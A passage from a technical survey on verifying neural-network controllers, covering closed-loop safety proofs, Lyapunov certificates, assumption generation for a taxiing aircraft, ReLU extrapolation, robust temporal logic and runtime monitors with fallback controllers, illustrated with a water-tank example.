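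For the cruise control, the tool took 47 to 300 seconds to either prove a network safe or list all its counterexamples, depending on the network's size and the linear pieces. Teuber and colleagues also trained a controller to steer a Zeppelin in wind. The controller performed very well in trials, but the analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

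The largest test used the VerticalCAS networks, which have 270 ReLUs each. Teuber and colleagues examined eight networks, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict". The intruder flies level, up to 8,000 feet above or below, and the aircraft are between 6 and 40 seconds from a near mid-air collision. The two networks that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six failed, and each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one case, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

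Even the two successful proofs are narrow. Following earlier work, Teuber and colleagues ignored cases in which a network advises "clear of conflict", so the proofs do not rule out a network giving that advice when it should issue a warning. A partial search found counterexamples for these two networks too when the intruder climbs or descends.

The counterexamples also differ from Bak and Tran's, which begin outside the system's range and follow a whole encounter. A VerSAILLE counterexample can begin at any state in the invariant with any previous advisory, so it may begin in a situation that the networks would never bring about. An engineer could try to exclude such states with a smaller invariant, but would have to prove that the system never leaves it.

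### Choosing the network's condition to support a theorem

VerSAILLE's two proofs come from separate programs, and Daggitt and colleagues object that only an argument on paper connects them. They use Vehicle, a language in which an engineer writes the network's specification once. Vehicle translates it into queries for a verifier and into a statement for an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks a mathematical proof step by step. If N is the network, ψ its specification and Φ the safety of the whole system, the two parts are

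ψ(N) and, for all f: ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(system with f).

The verifier proves the first part. The theorem prover checks the second part, which holds for every function f and can therefore be checked without using the network's weights.

Their introductory example is a car in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and changes the car's sideways velocity. The specification is

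|x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ |f(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25.

The car's equations of motion give its next position as the sum of four terms: the network's deviation from x₁ − 2x₀, the change in the wind, minus twice the current sensor error, and the previous sensor error. Their sizes add up to less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3. The car therefore stays within 3 units of the centre, its next reading stays within 3.25, and the precondition holds again. The plant model is permissive, since it limits changes in the wind but not the wind itself, which can grow without limit because the model also allows the car's sideways velocity to do so.

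The main case study is a device that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic. The network receives the current drug concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. Daggitt and colleagues want a theorem that the concentration never exceeds a limit C_safe. Their plant model treats the body as a single volume of blood V_d. A dose D raises the concentration after a time t by

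C(D, t) = D·k_a / (V_d·(k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t)),

where k_a and k_e describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The contribution rises to a peak at t* = ln(k_a/k_e) / (k_a − k_e) and then falls. If c is the concentration when the network chooses a dose, the specification requires

c + C(f(x), t*) ≤ C_safe.

The proof is again by induction. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit up to a new dose. The device waits at least t* between doses, so every earlier dose has reached its peak and its contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most its peak. Since the current concentration plus that peak is within the limit, the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

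With k_a = 3.5 and k_e = 4.5, the values Daggitt and colleagues used for one verification, the peak is about 0.32·D/V_d. If the limit were 20 milligrams per litre and the patient were at 12, the network could output any dose up to about 25 milligrams per litre of blood volume without exceeding the limit.

They trained a small network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and the verifier Marabou proved that it meets the specification. The rest of the proof takes about 1,200 lines in the theorem prover Rocq. They believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that covers unlimited time for a neural controller of a continuously changing system. But Rocq does not check Marabou's answer, so an error in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the result.

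The Rocq theorem holds for any positive k_a and k_e that differ, but Marabou's proof used particular values, so a patient who eliminates the drug more slowly would need another verification. The theorem also takes the concentration from the model's equations, with no measurement error, and keeps the patient's other four inputs fixed throughout the treatment. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that the one-volume model is simple and that more detailed ones exist. The theorem rules out an overdose but not an ineffective treatment, since a network that always outputs a dose of zero satisfies it.

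### Lyapunov functions and their regions

In the tank, a range of levels was enough for an invariant. With two state variables, a box often fails. Suppose an aircraft has a sideways offset p from the centreline and a sideways speed v, in metres per step, and that its controller produces

next p = p + 0.5v, next v = 0.5v − 0.5p.

The box where p and v both lie between −1 and 1 is not invariant. At the corner (1, 1), the aircraft is at the edge of the box and moving outward, so it reaches (1.5, 0).

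A Lyapunov function V assigns every state a number that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and smaller after each step. Here V = p² + pv + v² works, because substituting the two equations shows that each step multiplies V by 0.75. The set of states with V ≤ c is called a sublevel set, and the system cannot leave it because V never rises. If the offset must stay within 3 metres, the largest suitable sublevel set is V ≤ 6.75, a tilted ellipse. This set excludes states such as an offset of 2.5 metres with an outward speed of 2, from which the aircraft would reach 3.5 metres in one step. Because V drops at each step, the system can also tolerate small disturbances, provided that none of them can carry a state across the boundary.

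Researchers usually cannot guess such a function for a neural controller, so they train a second network to act as V and use a verifier to try to prove that it decreases. The benchmark LSNC-ReLU in the 2026 verification competition does this for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. Each instance covers a randomly chosen ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂. Proofs for several rings establish a guarantee for the whole region only if the rings cover it without gaps. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark also replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that verifiers do not have to handle sines and cosines. A proof would apply to the quadrotor itself only if the approximation error had a known bound and V decreased by enough to offset that error.

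The cersyve benchmark tests directly for an invariant. A trained network called a safety certificate marks a region of the state space, and the verifier has to prove that the region contains no forbidden state and that the controlled system never leaves it. The benchmark combines the certificate, the controller and the system's dynamics into a single network, so an ordinary verifier can check one step of the closed loop. Each control task has two certificates, one straight from initial training and one tuned further, which may explain why the tools proved half of the instances and refuted the other half. A counterexample does not show that the controller is unsafe, because a different region might still be an invariant.

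### What the rest of the system requires of the network

For a network that reads camera images, the engineer may have no usable precondition on the pixels. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead derive requirements for the network from the system's other components. Their system steers a taxiing aircraft using TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates the aircraft's offset from the centreline and its heading. Their industry partner's safety limits are an offset of 8 metres and a heading error of 35 degrees.

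The model divides the aircraft's offset into left, centre and right, and its heading into left, straight and right. It represents the controller and the aircraft as moves between these states. With perfect estimates, the modelled aircraft never violates the limits. The next step allows the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. A program traces each resulting violation backward to find the estimates that make it unavoidable, and forbids them. The estimates still allowed define the weakest assumption. The modelled aircraft stays safe with every perception network that satisfies this assumption, and can violate the limits with any network that does not.

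Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right and points between 11.66 and 35 degrees to the right. Only a left turn keeps it within the limits. Three of the nine possible estimates cause the controller to turn left: the correct one, "right of centre but pointing straight", and "on the centreline but pointing right". The network may therefore mistake the heading for straight or the position for centred, but not both. This requirement is much weaker than accuracy. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their partner uses such conditions to work out requirements for the network.

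The version of the assumption that refers only to estimates has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. With the offset divided into 101 intervals instead of three, the assumption had 301 states and the model 92,709, and the calculation took 82 seconds. TaxiNet's size does not affect these figures because the method never analyses the network.

For the same reason, somebody still has to show that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof infeasible because it would require a description of the camera, the light and everything else that affects the image. The closed-loop proof with generated taxiing images avoids this problem, but it covers only images that the generator can produce.

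They instead measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images and used the error frequencies to calculate the probability that its estimates violate the assumption at some point during taxiing. This probability approaches 1 over time for both versions they tested, even though one was more accurate than the other. Even a violation rate of one in 1,000 per step would give a 63% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent steps. A violation does not necessarily take the aircraft off the taxiway. This version of the assumption has to forbid some harmless sequences of estimates because the software has no access to the aircraft's true position during operation.

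## What remains of the guarantee when an input leaves the region?

The calculation for TaxiNet implies that a network that runs for long enough will almost certainly receive an input that violates its assumption. The proof doesn't establish whether the output for that input will be good or bad. When P is false, the statement "if P, then Q" is true whatever the output is, just as it is when no input satisfies P.

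In the tank, 90.25% of the square lies outside the band |x₂ − x₁| ≤ 0.5. The network still satisfies f ≤ 3 on about 59% of that area, including every pair in which the level falls. The proof for the band covers neither a sudden rise from 3 to 4 metres, which gives f = 2 and is harmless, nor a rise from 9 to 10, which gives f = 4 and exceeds the bound.

### Four causes of a departure

| Cause | Example in the tank | Do the readings match the water? | How long does it last? |
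|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but real state | A burst water main raises the level by 0.8 metres in 10 seconds | Yes | Until the event ends |
| Faulty sensor | The gauge jumps from 5 to 10 metres while the water stays at 5 | No | Until somebody repairs it |
| Worn or altered plant | A worn inlet valve lets in 20% more water | Yes | It recurs whenever the inlet is fully open |
| Wrongly derived limit | The engineer overlooked that the tank narrows near the top | Yes | It has recurred since the first day |

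The cause determines what a good output would be. When the water main bursts, the pump should run hard, so a high command is at least better than a low one. When the gauge jumps from 5 to 10, the network outputs f = 12 and would drain a tank that is only half full. Capping the command at 3 would satisfy the postcondition and protect the motor, but the command would still be wrong.

A worn valve or a wrong limit keeps causing the same departure from the region, so the engineer has to derive a new precondition and repeat the proof. The wrong limit is harder to find because inspecting the tank will show every part working as designed.

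A sensor can also fail without violating the precondition. If the gauge sticks at 5 metres, every pair of readings is (5, 5), which lies in the middle of the band. The network correctly outputs zero for those readings while the tank fills. The claim about the tank then fails even though the proof about the network still applies.

Research papers rarely cover what happens after an input leaves the region. In the survey by Li and colleagues, 27% of the guarantee labels are for safety and 4% are for resilience, which means recovering from faults or losing performance gradually.

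### ReLU networks far from their training data

An input that violates the precondition often lies outside the training data too. Even there, the output of a ReLU network must eventually change linearly along any straight ray. For each fixed combination of active and inactive ReLUs, the network is an affine function. There are finitely many combinations, and each applies on a convex region. A ray that leaves a convex region can't re-enter it, so it must eventually stay in one region.

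Suppose the tank's first reading is 0 and its second is t. The network's output is 2t up to t = 8 and 3t − 8 for larger t. If a broken gauge gives a second reading of 100 metres, the network sends a command of 292 to the motor, which tolerates at most 3.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% along almost every ray, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in any of the network's linear regions. A classifier usually converts its class scores into confidences with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If there are two classes and their scores grow as 3t and 2t along a ray, the confidence in the first class is 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). That is 73% at t = 1 and more than 99.99%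 at t = 10, even though the input is becoming less like the training data. A rule that rejects low-confidence predictions therefore doesn't catch these inputs.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not directly apply to images, whose pixels have a fixed range. It also does not directly apply to a gauge that cannot report more than 10 metres.

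Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the linear behaviour begins almost immediately outside the training range. They trained networks on various curves and fitted straight lines to the predictions beyond the data. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that, for infinitely wide two-layer networks, the slope settles at a rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

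Many physical laws are not linear, so this limitation matters. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that decelerates at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second and 160 metres from 40. If a network is trained only on speeds up to 20 and continues the curve as a straight line, it predicts 120 metres at 40, which is 40 metres too short. Xu and colleagues found that when the true relationship is linear, networks extrapolate well if the training data cover every direction from the origin, and much worse if the data cover only some.

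A later paper, *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025), proves that an infinitely wide network extrapolates quadratically near the origin if all its training data lie very far from it. This result applies to the infinite-width limit, and a ReLU network of finite size is still piecewise linear everywhere.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on more realistic inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. The less these inputs resembled the training data, the closer the predictions came to a constant, usually near the best single prediction possible without seeing the input. The researchers attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing smaller values in the later layers, so that the constants the network adds at each layer dominate the result. This doesn't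 contradict the result of Hein and colleagues, which concerns inputs that grow ever larger in one direction.

Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training objective so that the constant is a cautious action. In one experiment, a correct classification earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class would earn −3.5 on average, so the best constant choice is to abstain. But for a pump network trained to minimise squared error, the constant would be the average recorded command, which is probably too low in a flood. The pattern also failed on inputs designed to fool the network, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise when it holds.

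Designers can also change the network's structure by adding layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single use of it keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however extreme the input. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In the paper's experiments with ordinary two-layer networks, the outputs continued the trend at the edge of the data without layer normalisation and levelled off with it.

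The theorem bounds only the expected output, averaged over the random weights from which training starts. Ziomek and colleagues also show that some weights fit the training data well and still give unbounded outputs, even with layer normalisation. Even a bounded output can be far too large, since a limit of 50 would not protect a motor that tolerates 3.

### A guarantee that weakens with distance

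An engineer who has the trained weights doesn't need to rely on such tendencies. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the output can change with the input:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

Suppose a verifier has proved f ≤ c throughout the region. Let x be an input outside it and x′ the nearest input inside, at a distance δ. Then

f(x) ≤ f(x′) + |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ c + L·δ.

So the output can exceed its limit by at most an amount proportional to the distance from the region.

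In the tank, let the level jump d metres beyond the limit, so that x₂ − x₁ = 0.5 + d, with both readings still between 0 and 10. Raising x₁ by d would bring the pair back into the band, and each metre of change in x₁ changes the output by at most 2. Therefore

f ≤ 3 + 2d.

The bound is exact when the second reading is 10 metres. If that reading exceeds 10 metres, the output can grow by 3 for each extra metre.

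The bound is this tight because we used the slope for only one reading. A single constant L for the whole network gives a looser bound. If we measure distance as the larger of the two coordinate differences, L is 2 + 3 = 5 and the nearest pair in the band is d/2 away, which gives f ≤ 3 + 2.5d. The smallest valid L is hard to compute for large networks, so a common shortcut is to multiply together the largest amplification of each layer, which for the tank gives 2 × 3 = 6 instead of 5. The excess compounds with depth. If each of six layers contributes a factor that is 20% too high, the product is about three times what it should be.

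The constant must also be valid outside the region, because the derivation compares a point outside with a point inside. An estimate from recorded readings is not enough.

A verifier can produce a graded guarantee without any Lipschitz constant. The engineer widens the precondition in steps and asks for the smallest provable limit each time:

| Largest permitted rise | Proved limit on f | What the wider precondition allows for |
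|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 3 | Normal operation |
| 0.6 m | 3.2 | The worn inlet valve |
| 1 m | 4 | One missing reading |
| 10 m | 22 | Any pair within the gauge's range |

Each row is an ordinary proof. Together they tell the engineer what a stronger motor would buy.

The output of a network that chooses among a few actions, such as ACAS Xu, cannot be slightly wrong, but the choice can still have a margin. If the best score leads every other by at least m throughout the region, and no score changes by more than L per unit of distance, then the choice stays the same up to a distance of m/(2L) from the region. Beyond that, the bound allows any action.

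The Lipschitz bound also limits the effect of a faulty gauge. If each reading is off by at most e metres, the command changes by at most 5e, the same amount by which such errors raised the maximum earlier. For the gauge that jumped from 5 to 10, the bound allows the command to be off by 25, so the guarantee is of little use for large faults.

### Does the system recover?

In a closed loop, an input that leaves the region can still affect the system after it returns. Control engineers describe recovery with a property called input-to-state stability, which bounds the state's distance from its target by two terms. One depends on the starting distance and fades with time, and the other grows with the largest disturbance and is zero when there is no disturbance.

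Recall the controller g(h) = 0.5·ReLU(h − 8), which keeps the level at or below 9 metres if the inflow adds at most 0.5 metres between readings. Let the inflow exceed this limit by up to s metres, and let eₖ be the height above 9 metres after k readings, or zero if the level is lower. Assume for now that the drain can lower the level by 1 metre between readings, twice its earlier capacity. Until the tank overflows, each step gives eₖ₊₁ ≤ 0.5eₖ + s, and repeating this gives

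eₖ ≤ e₀/2ᵏ + 2s.

A permanent excess of 0.1 metres therefore raises the highest level by at most 0.2 metres. Once the excess ends, any remaining height above 9 metres at least halves with each reading.

The original drain, however, cannot keep up, as was the case with the larger inlet pipe. An excess of 0.1 metres fills the tank in 100 seconds. A small violation of the precondition causes total failure, although the network's command changes only slightly.

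Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, build the idea of proportionate failure into the specification language. Linear temporal logic describes sequences of events that go on forever. In its usual form, the specification "if p holds at every step, then q holds at every step" is satisfied as soon as p fails once, even if q never holds again. Tabuada and Neider distinguish five degrees to which "p holds at every step" can be true. If their version of the specification is fully true, a weaker assumption still earns a weaker guarantee:

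| How often p holds | What must be true of q |
|---|---|
| At every step | It holds at every step |
| At all but finitely many steps | It holds at all but finitely many steps |
| Infinitely often, but it also fails infinitely often | It holds infinitely often |
| At least once, but only finitely often | It holds at least once |
| Never | Nothing |

The original proof already provides all of this for the tank's two-reading network. If p means that the readings lie in the band and q means that f ≤ 3, then q holds at every step where p holds.

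A condition on the water level is harder to meet. Suppose a single surge takes the level from 9 to 9.4 metres, after which the inlet stays fully open but within its limit. With the larger drain, the level falls to 9.2, then 9.1, and continues toward 9. With the original drain, it stays at 9.4, so one violation causes the requirement "the level is at most 9.1 metres" to fail at every later step, and the system does not meet the robust specification.

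Designers can use this logic without supplying any numbers, whereas several earlier approaches needed a cost or an error function. But the logic does not account for amounts. It does not distinguish one failure from a million, since both are finite, or a level of 9.11 metres from an overflow. Input-to-state stability does give amounts, but deriving them requires a model of the plant.

Verification also takes more computation with the extra truth values. For a formula with n parts, the standard construction grows in proportion to 2ⁿ and the robust version in proportion to 5ⁿ. For ten parts, these factors are 1,024 and about 9.8 million. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) presents a restricted form of the logic that needs smaller constructions, and *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (Zimmermann, 2023) extends the approach to systems that behave randomly.

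### How often may the precondition fail?

A bad output occurs either outside the precondition or inside it, so

Pr(Q fails) ≤ Pr(P fails) + Pr(P holds and Q fails).

If a verifier has proved the specification, the last term is zero for the network's formula. The chance of a bad output is then at most the chance that an input leaves the region, and may be much lower, since many inputs outside the region are harmless.

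A precondition that fails only once in 10,000 readings still fails about 8.6 times a day on a sensor that takes one reading a second, or 86,400 a day. On the tank's gauge, which takes a reading every 10 seconds, it would fail about six times a week.

These averages assume that the failure rate stays constant over time (stationarity). They hold whether or not the failures are independent, but how the failures are spread over time depends on whether they are. If the 8.6 daily failures are independent, the probability of a day without any is about 0.02%. If they come in bursts of 100 consecutive readings with the same daily average, a burst occurs about every 12 days, and about 92% of days have no failure. A closed loop may recover from a single bad command but not from 100 in a row, so the engineer needs to know which case applies.

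As with the bearing windows, how much evidence a log provides depends on whether its readings are independent. About 30,000 independent readings with no violation give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. At one reading a second, collecting 30,000 readings takes a little over eight hours. But one dry night of readings doesn't show that the tank is safe in a storm, because successive readings are closely related and the weather changes.

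The graded guarantee makes the probability bound more informative. Suppose the level rises by more than 0.5 metres in one reading out of 10,000, but by more than 1 metre in only one out of a million. Since a rise of up to 1 metre gives f ≤ 4, the command exceeds 4 at most once in a million readings, which for the tank is about once in 116 days.

For cameras, engineers can't easily estimate the chance that P fails, because they have no usable condition on the pixels. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, instead ask whether a statistical model of the perception errors still fits in a new environment. Their method has three steps:

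1. Record how often the network makes each error in each state of the system, and turn the frequencies into intervals of plausible probabilities.
2. Use a model checker to compute the lowest probability of safe behaviour that these intervals allow, 1 − β.
3. Collect new data in the new environment and estimate the probability that its error rates lie inside the intervals, 1 − γ.

The result is a nested claim that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. If 1 − γ is 90%, 1 − β is 95%, and nothing is known about safety when the model does not fit, the overall probability of safety is at least 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. Li and colleagues recommend this nested form in general because it separates the randomness in collecting the data from the randomness in each run.

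Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that uses a camera to estimate its position and must gain momentum to climb a hill. They report that the method reliably distinguished the original environment from altered ones. The theory assumes that the recorded runs are independent and come from the environment the claim is about, so the claim is no longer justified if the light or weather later changes.

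They compute a confidence for each state and take the median, because a few states with little data would make the minimum uselessly low. This is also a weak point, since the median can be high even if the model fits badly in almost half of the states, possibly including the dangerous ones. Even the minimum can overstate the confidence in the whole model. If 100 states each fit with 99% confidence, and these estimates are independent, the chance that all of them fit is only about 37%.

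## How is a departure detected, and does the check withstand an attacker?

The simplest runtime monitor evaluates the precondition on every input before the network's output takes effect. For the tank, it subtracts one reading from the next and compares the difference with 0.5 metres. If the pair satisfies the precondition, the network's command goes to the pump. Otherwise the monitor blocks the command, and another controller has to run the pump. Apart from rounding errors, the monitor flags every pair that violates the precondition and no pair that satisfies it.

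It can still be wrong about the tank, because it receives readings and not the water level. It therefore misses the stuck gauge described earlier. An engineer can catch this fault by adding flow meters to the inlet and the drain. The conservation law then predicts the change in level from the two flows, and the monitor compares the prediction with the gauge. If the gauge can err by 0.05 metres and each flow meter by 0.02 cubic metres per second, the two can disagree over one interval by up to

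2 × 0.05 + (2 × 0.02) × 10 / 20 = 0.12 metres

although nothing is broken. An alarm set just above 0.12 metres catches the stuck gauge within one interval if the meters show a net inflow of more than 0.24 cubic metres per second. At 0.1 cubic metres per second, the monitor has to compare changes over four intervals. The alarm shows that the instruments disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

### Monitors that follow a sequence

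Some preconditions concern the order of the inputs, so the monitor needs a memory. An automaton provides one in the form of a finite set of states and a rule for moving between them at each input. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, use automata that can also store earlier values. With A for the assumption and G for the guarantee, they turn the contract "A implies G" into

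(A ⇒ G) and (not A ⇒ alarm).

The example is a conventional program that uses a stream of GPS points to calculate distance travelled. Each point is a line with a timestamp, a latitude between −90 and 90 and a longitude between −180 and 180, and the timestamps must never decrease. The monitor checks the numbers after a standard input routine has read them, so it can miss parts of the input that the routine hides.

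If a new sensor adds the altitude to every point, a program that reads one number at a time mistakes the altitude for the next timestamp and the next timestamp for a latitude. Some value will probably soon fall outside its allowed range or put the timestamps out of order, and the monitor will raise repeated alarms. A program that reads whole lines ignores the extra number and still calculates the right distance. If the line breaks disappear instead, the program that reads one number at a time is unaffected, but the one that reads whole lines treats the entire stream as one line, keeps only the first point and reports a wrong distance. No alarm sounds because that point satisfies every condition. A count of the points at the end of the stream would reveal the loss.

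Before using such a monitor, Sokolsky and colleagues check that it accepts every input the contract allows, which rules out false alarms. They leave open how to characterise the violations it misses.

The TaxiNet assumption is an automaton that can also run as a monitor. In the coarse model, the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. If an estimate makes the controller turn right, the modelled aircraft reaches the position discussed earlier, where only three estimates are safe. The automaton accepts those three and stops the system at any other. It doesn't need the true position as an input, because the starting point and the commands determine the position in the model. A gust that pushes the real aircraft sideways would make the automaton's state wrong.

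Păsăreanu and colleagues publish how often one version of TaxiNet makes each error. If errors in offset and heading are independent, those frequencies give about a 26% chance that the next estimate stops the system in this position. These alarms are correct in the model, where any other command breaks a safety limit. But an operator would hardly accept a taxiing system that stops so often, and would need a better network before the monitor became useful.

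### Unfamiliar activity inside the network

When the input is a camera image, engineers can check whether the network processes it in a familiar way. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, build such a monitor after training:

1. Run the training images through the network again and keep those that it classifies correctly.
2. For each image, record which ReLUs in a late layer are active and which are not.
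3. Store the set of patterns for each class in a compact data structure called a binary decision diagram.
4. Enlarge each set with all patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ neurons.

During operation, the monitor raises an alarm if the pattern is not in the set for the class that the network predicts.

The tank's network has two ReLUs, so it has four possible activation patterns. The log contains only two of these patterns because the second ReLU was never active during the dry summer, when the level stayed between 3 and 7 metres. A monitor with γ = 0 raises an alarm whenever the level exceeds 8 metres, although the proof covers those levels. It also accepts a jump from 3 to 7 metres, which violates the precondition, because the jump produces the same pattern as a small rise. With γ = 1, the monitor accepts all four patterns and never raises an alarm.

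Cheng and colleagues monitored a layer of 40 neurons in a network that classified handwritten digits with an error rate of 1.19%. The table gives their percentages as counts for the standard set of 10,000 test images.

| γ | Images with an alarm | Misclassified among them | Share of all 119 errors | False alarms among correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 6.9% |
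| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 0.4% |

Even the lowest false-alarm rate, 0.4%, would be a nuisance on a machine. At one image per second, it would produce about 15 false alarms an hour. The monitor also misses 84% of the errors at that setting.

The results for traffic signs look better. Cheng and colleagues built a monitor only for the stop sign, using a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer. With γ = 3, the monitor raised an alarm for 4.58% of the images, and 54.54% of those were misclassified. All the published percentages for this test fit a set of 240 images. If the set had that size, the monitor flagged 11 images, 6 of them misclassified, and raising γ from 0 to 3 reduced the false alarms from 71 to 5 and the detected errors only from 8 to 6. That reduction in false alarms is worth missing two more errors, but the counts are too small to establish a false-alarm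 rate for a vehicle.

These experiments used ordinary test images, so they measure how well unfamiliar patterns predict mistakes under the usual conditions, not how often the monitor detects fog or a dirty lens.

A range for each neuron contains more information than an on-off pattern. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) record the neuron values for each class, group them into clusters and draw the smallest box around each cluster. In the tank's summer log, the first ReLU never exceeds 0.5, so a box monitor catches the jump from 3 to 7 metres, which gives that ReLU a value of 4. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) also recommends unions of several sets, since a single convex region lets through inputs that fall between the clusters. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes another variation, in which a neuron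 can count as active when its value exceeds its average over the training data instead of zero.

Henzinger and colleagues tested unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset, such as five of the ten digits, and then showed them images from all the classes. A network cannot correctly classify images from the omitted classes, so every such image should cause an alarm. Larger boxes cause fewer false alarms but accept more of these images. With five digits omitted, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms on the test images. That figure was found using the test results, so new images could still cause false alarms.

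In another comparison, the researchers added the test images of the known classes to the data used to build the boxes. False alarms necessarily disappeared, because a box monitor accepts every correctly classified image used to build it, but the monitor still detected almost as many images from the omitted classes as before. For traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, the boxes were too tight, so the researchers enlarged them by 10%.

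The box monitor is also fast, taking 0.2 to 0.8 milliseconds per image on a laptop, depending on the dataset. It took 2 seconds to check four layers on the 10,000 digits, while the on-off monitor took 17 seconds to check one. The on-off monitor also ran out of memory on the 84-neuron layer.

Either kind of monitor checks the precondition of a proof only if the proof is about the same set of neuron values. The proof about right bends on the German motorway is one such proof. Without one, acceptance means only that the image produces values in one layer that resemble those from the training data. A network that ignores the difference between a wet and a dry runway will produce familiar values for both.

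### Confidence in several assumptions

A closed-loop proof often depends on several assumptions that no sensor reports directly, such as the starting position and the size of the measurement errors. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate the probability that each assumption holds and combine the estimates. Their method has three steps:

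1. Verify the system and write down the assumptions that together guarantee its safety.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it on recorded data, so that an assumption holds about 80% of the time when its monitor outputs 0.8.
3. Combine the outputs into a single confidence that the proof applies.

If the assumptions are independent and the proof needs all of them, it is natural to multiply their confidences, so two confidences of 0.9 give 0.81. Averaging is risky because a high value can hide a low one. For example, confidences of 0.99 and 0.01 average 0.5, although the proof almost certainly doesn't apply.

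The method rests on a simple inequality. If the assumptions guarantee safety, the system is safe at least as often as they hold:

Pr(safe) ≥ Pr(all assumptions hold).

If a monitor doesn't overestimate the probability that the assumptions hold, it doesn't overestimate the probability of safety. It may underestimate the probability of safety, because a system can remain safe when an assumption fails.

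Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a car that has to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, both with neural controllers. They measured how well each confidence separates safe from unsafe outcomes. A separation score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 is perfect. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the observed frequency of safety.

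| Source of the confidence | Car, separation | Car, calibration error | Underwater vehicle, separation | Underwater vehicle, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

For the car, the first monitor detected almost perfectly whether its own assumption held, with a score of 0.99. It predicted safety much less well because the other assumption could fail unnoticed. The product helped in both cases, but with a score of 0.78 it still gives an unsafe case higher confidence than a safe one in 22% of comparisons, so it is too weak to be the only trigger for an emergency stop.

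The product can also be overconfident. At the worst confidence level, it exceeded the observed frequency of safety by 18 percentage points for both systems. For the underwater vehicle, squaring the product removed the overconfidence but raised the average calibration error from 0.11 to 0.24. A designer who squares the product accepts more false alarms to get fewer missed alarms. When one cause, such as bad weather, can break both assumptions at once, the assumptions are not independent and the product is no longer justified.

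### Switching in time

An alarm is useful only if something safe can take over. The Simplex architecture keeps a simpler, verified fallback controller ready. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, follows the same idea and treats the learned component's output as untrusted even if its inputs are trustworthy. The monitor is conventional software that developers certify separately, and the fallback controller may operate the aircraft with restrictions.

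Detection and switching take time, and the machine keeps moving. If a state moves toward its limit at speed v, and detection plus switching takes time t, the switch has to begin at least v·t before the limit. The fallback controller may need a further distance b to stop the movement, and the measurement may be wrong by e. The required margin is therefore

v·t + b + e.

The car in the earlier braking example closes at 10 metres per second and needs b = 10 metres to brake. During a detection delay of 1.5 seconds, it closes another v·t = 15 metres, so a slow detector can use up more of the margin than braking does. The monitor has to act at 25 metres plus the measurement error. At twice the speed, that rises to 30 + 40 = 70 metres plus the measurement error.

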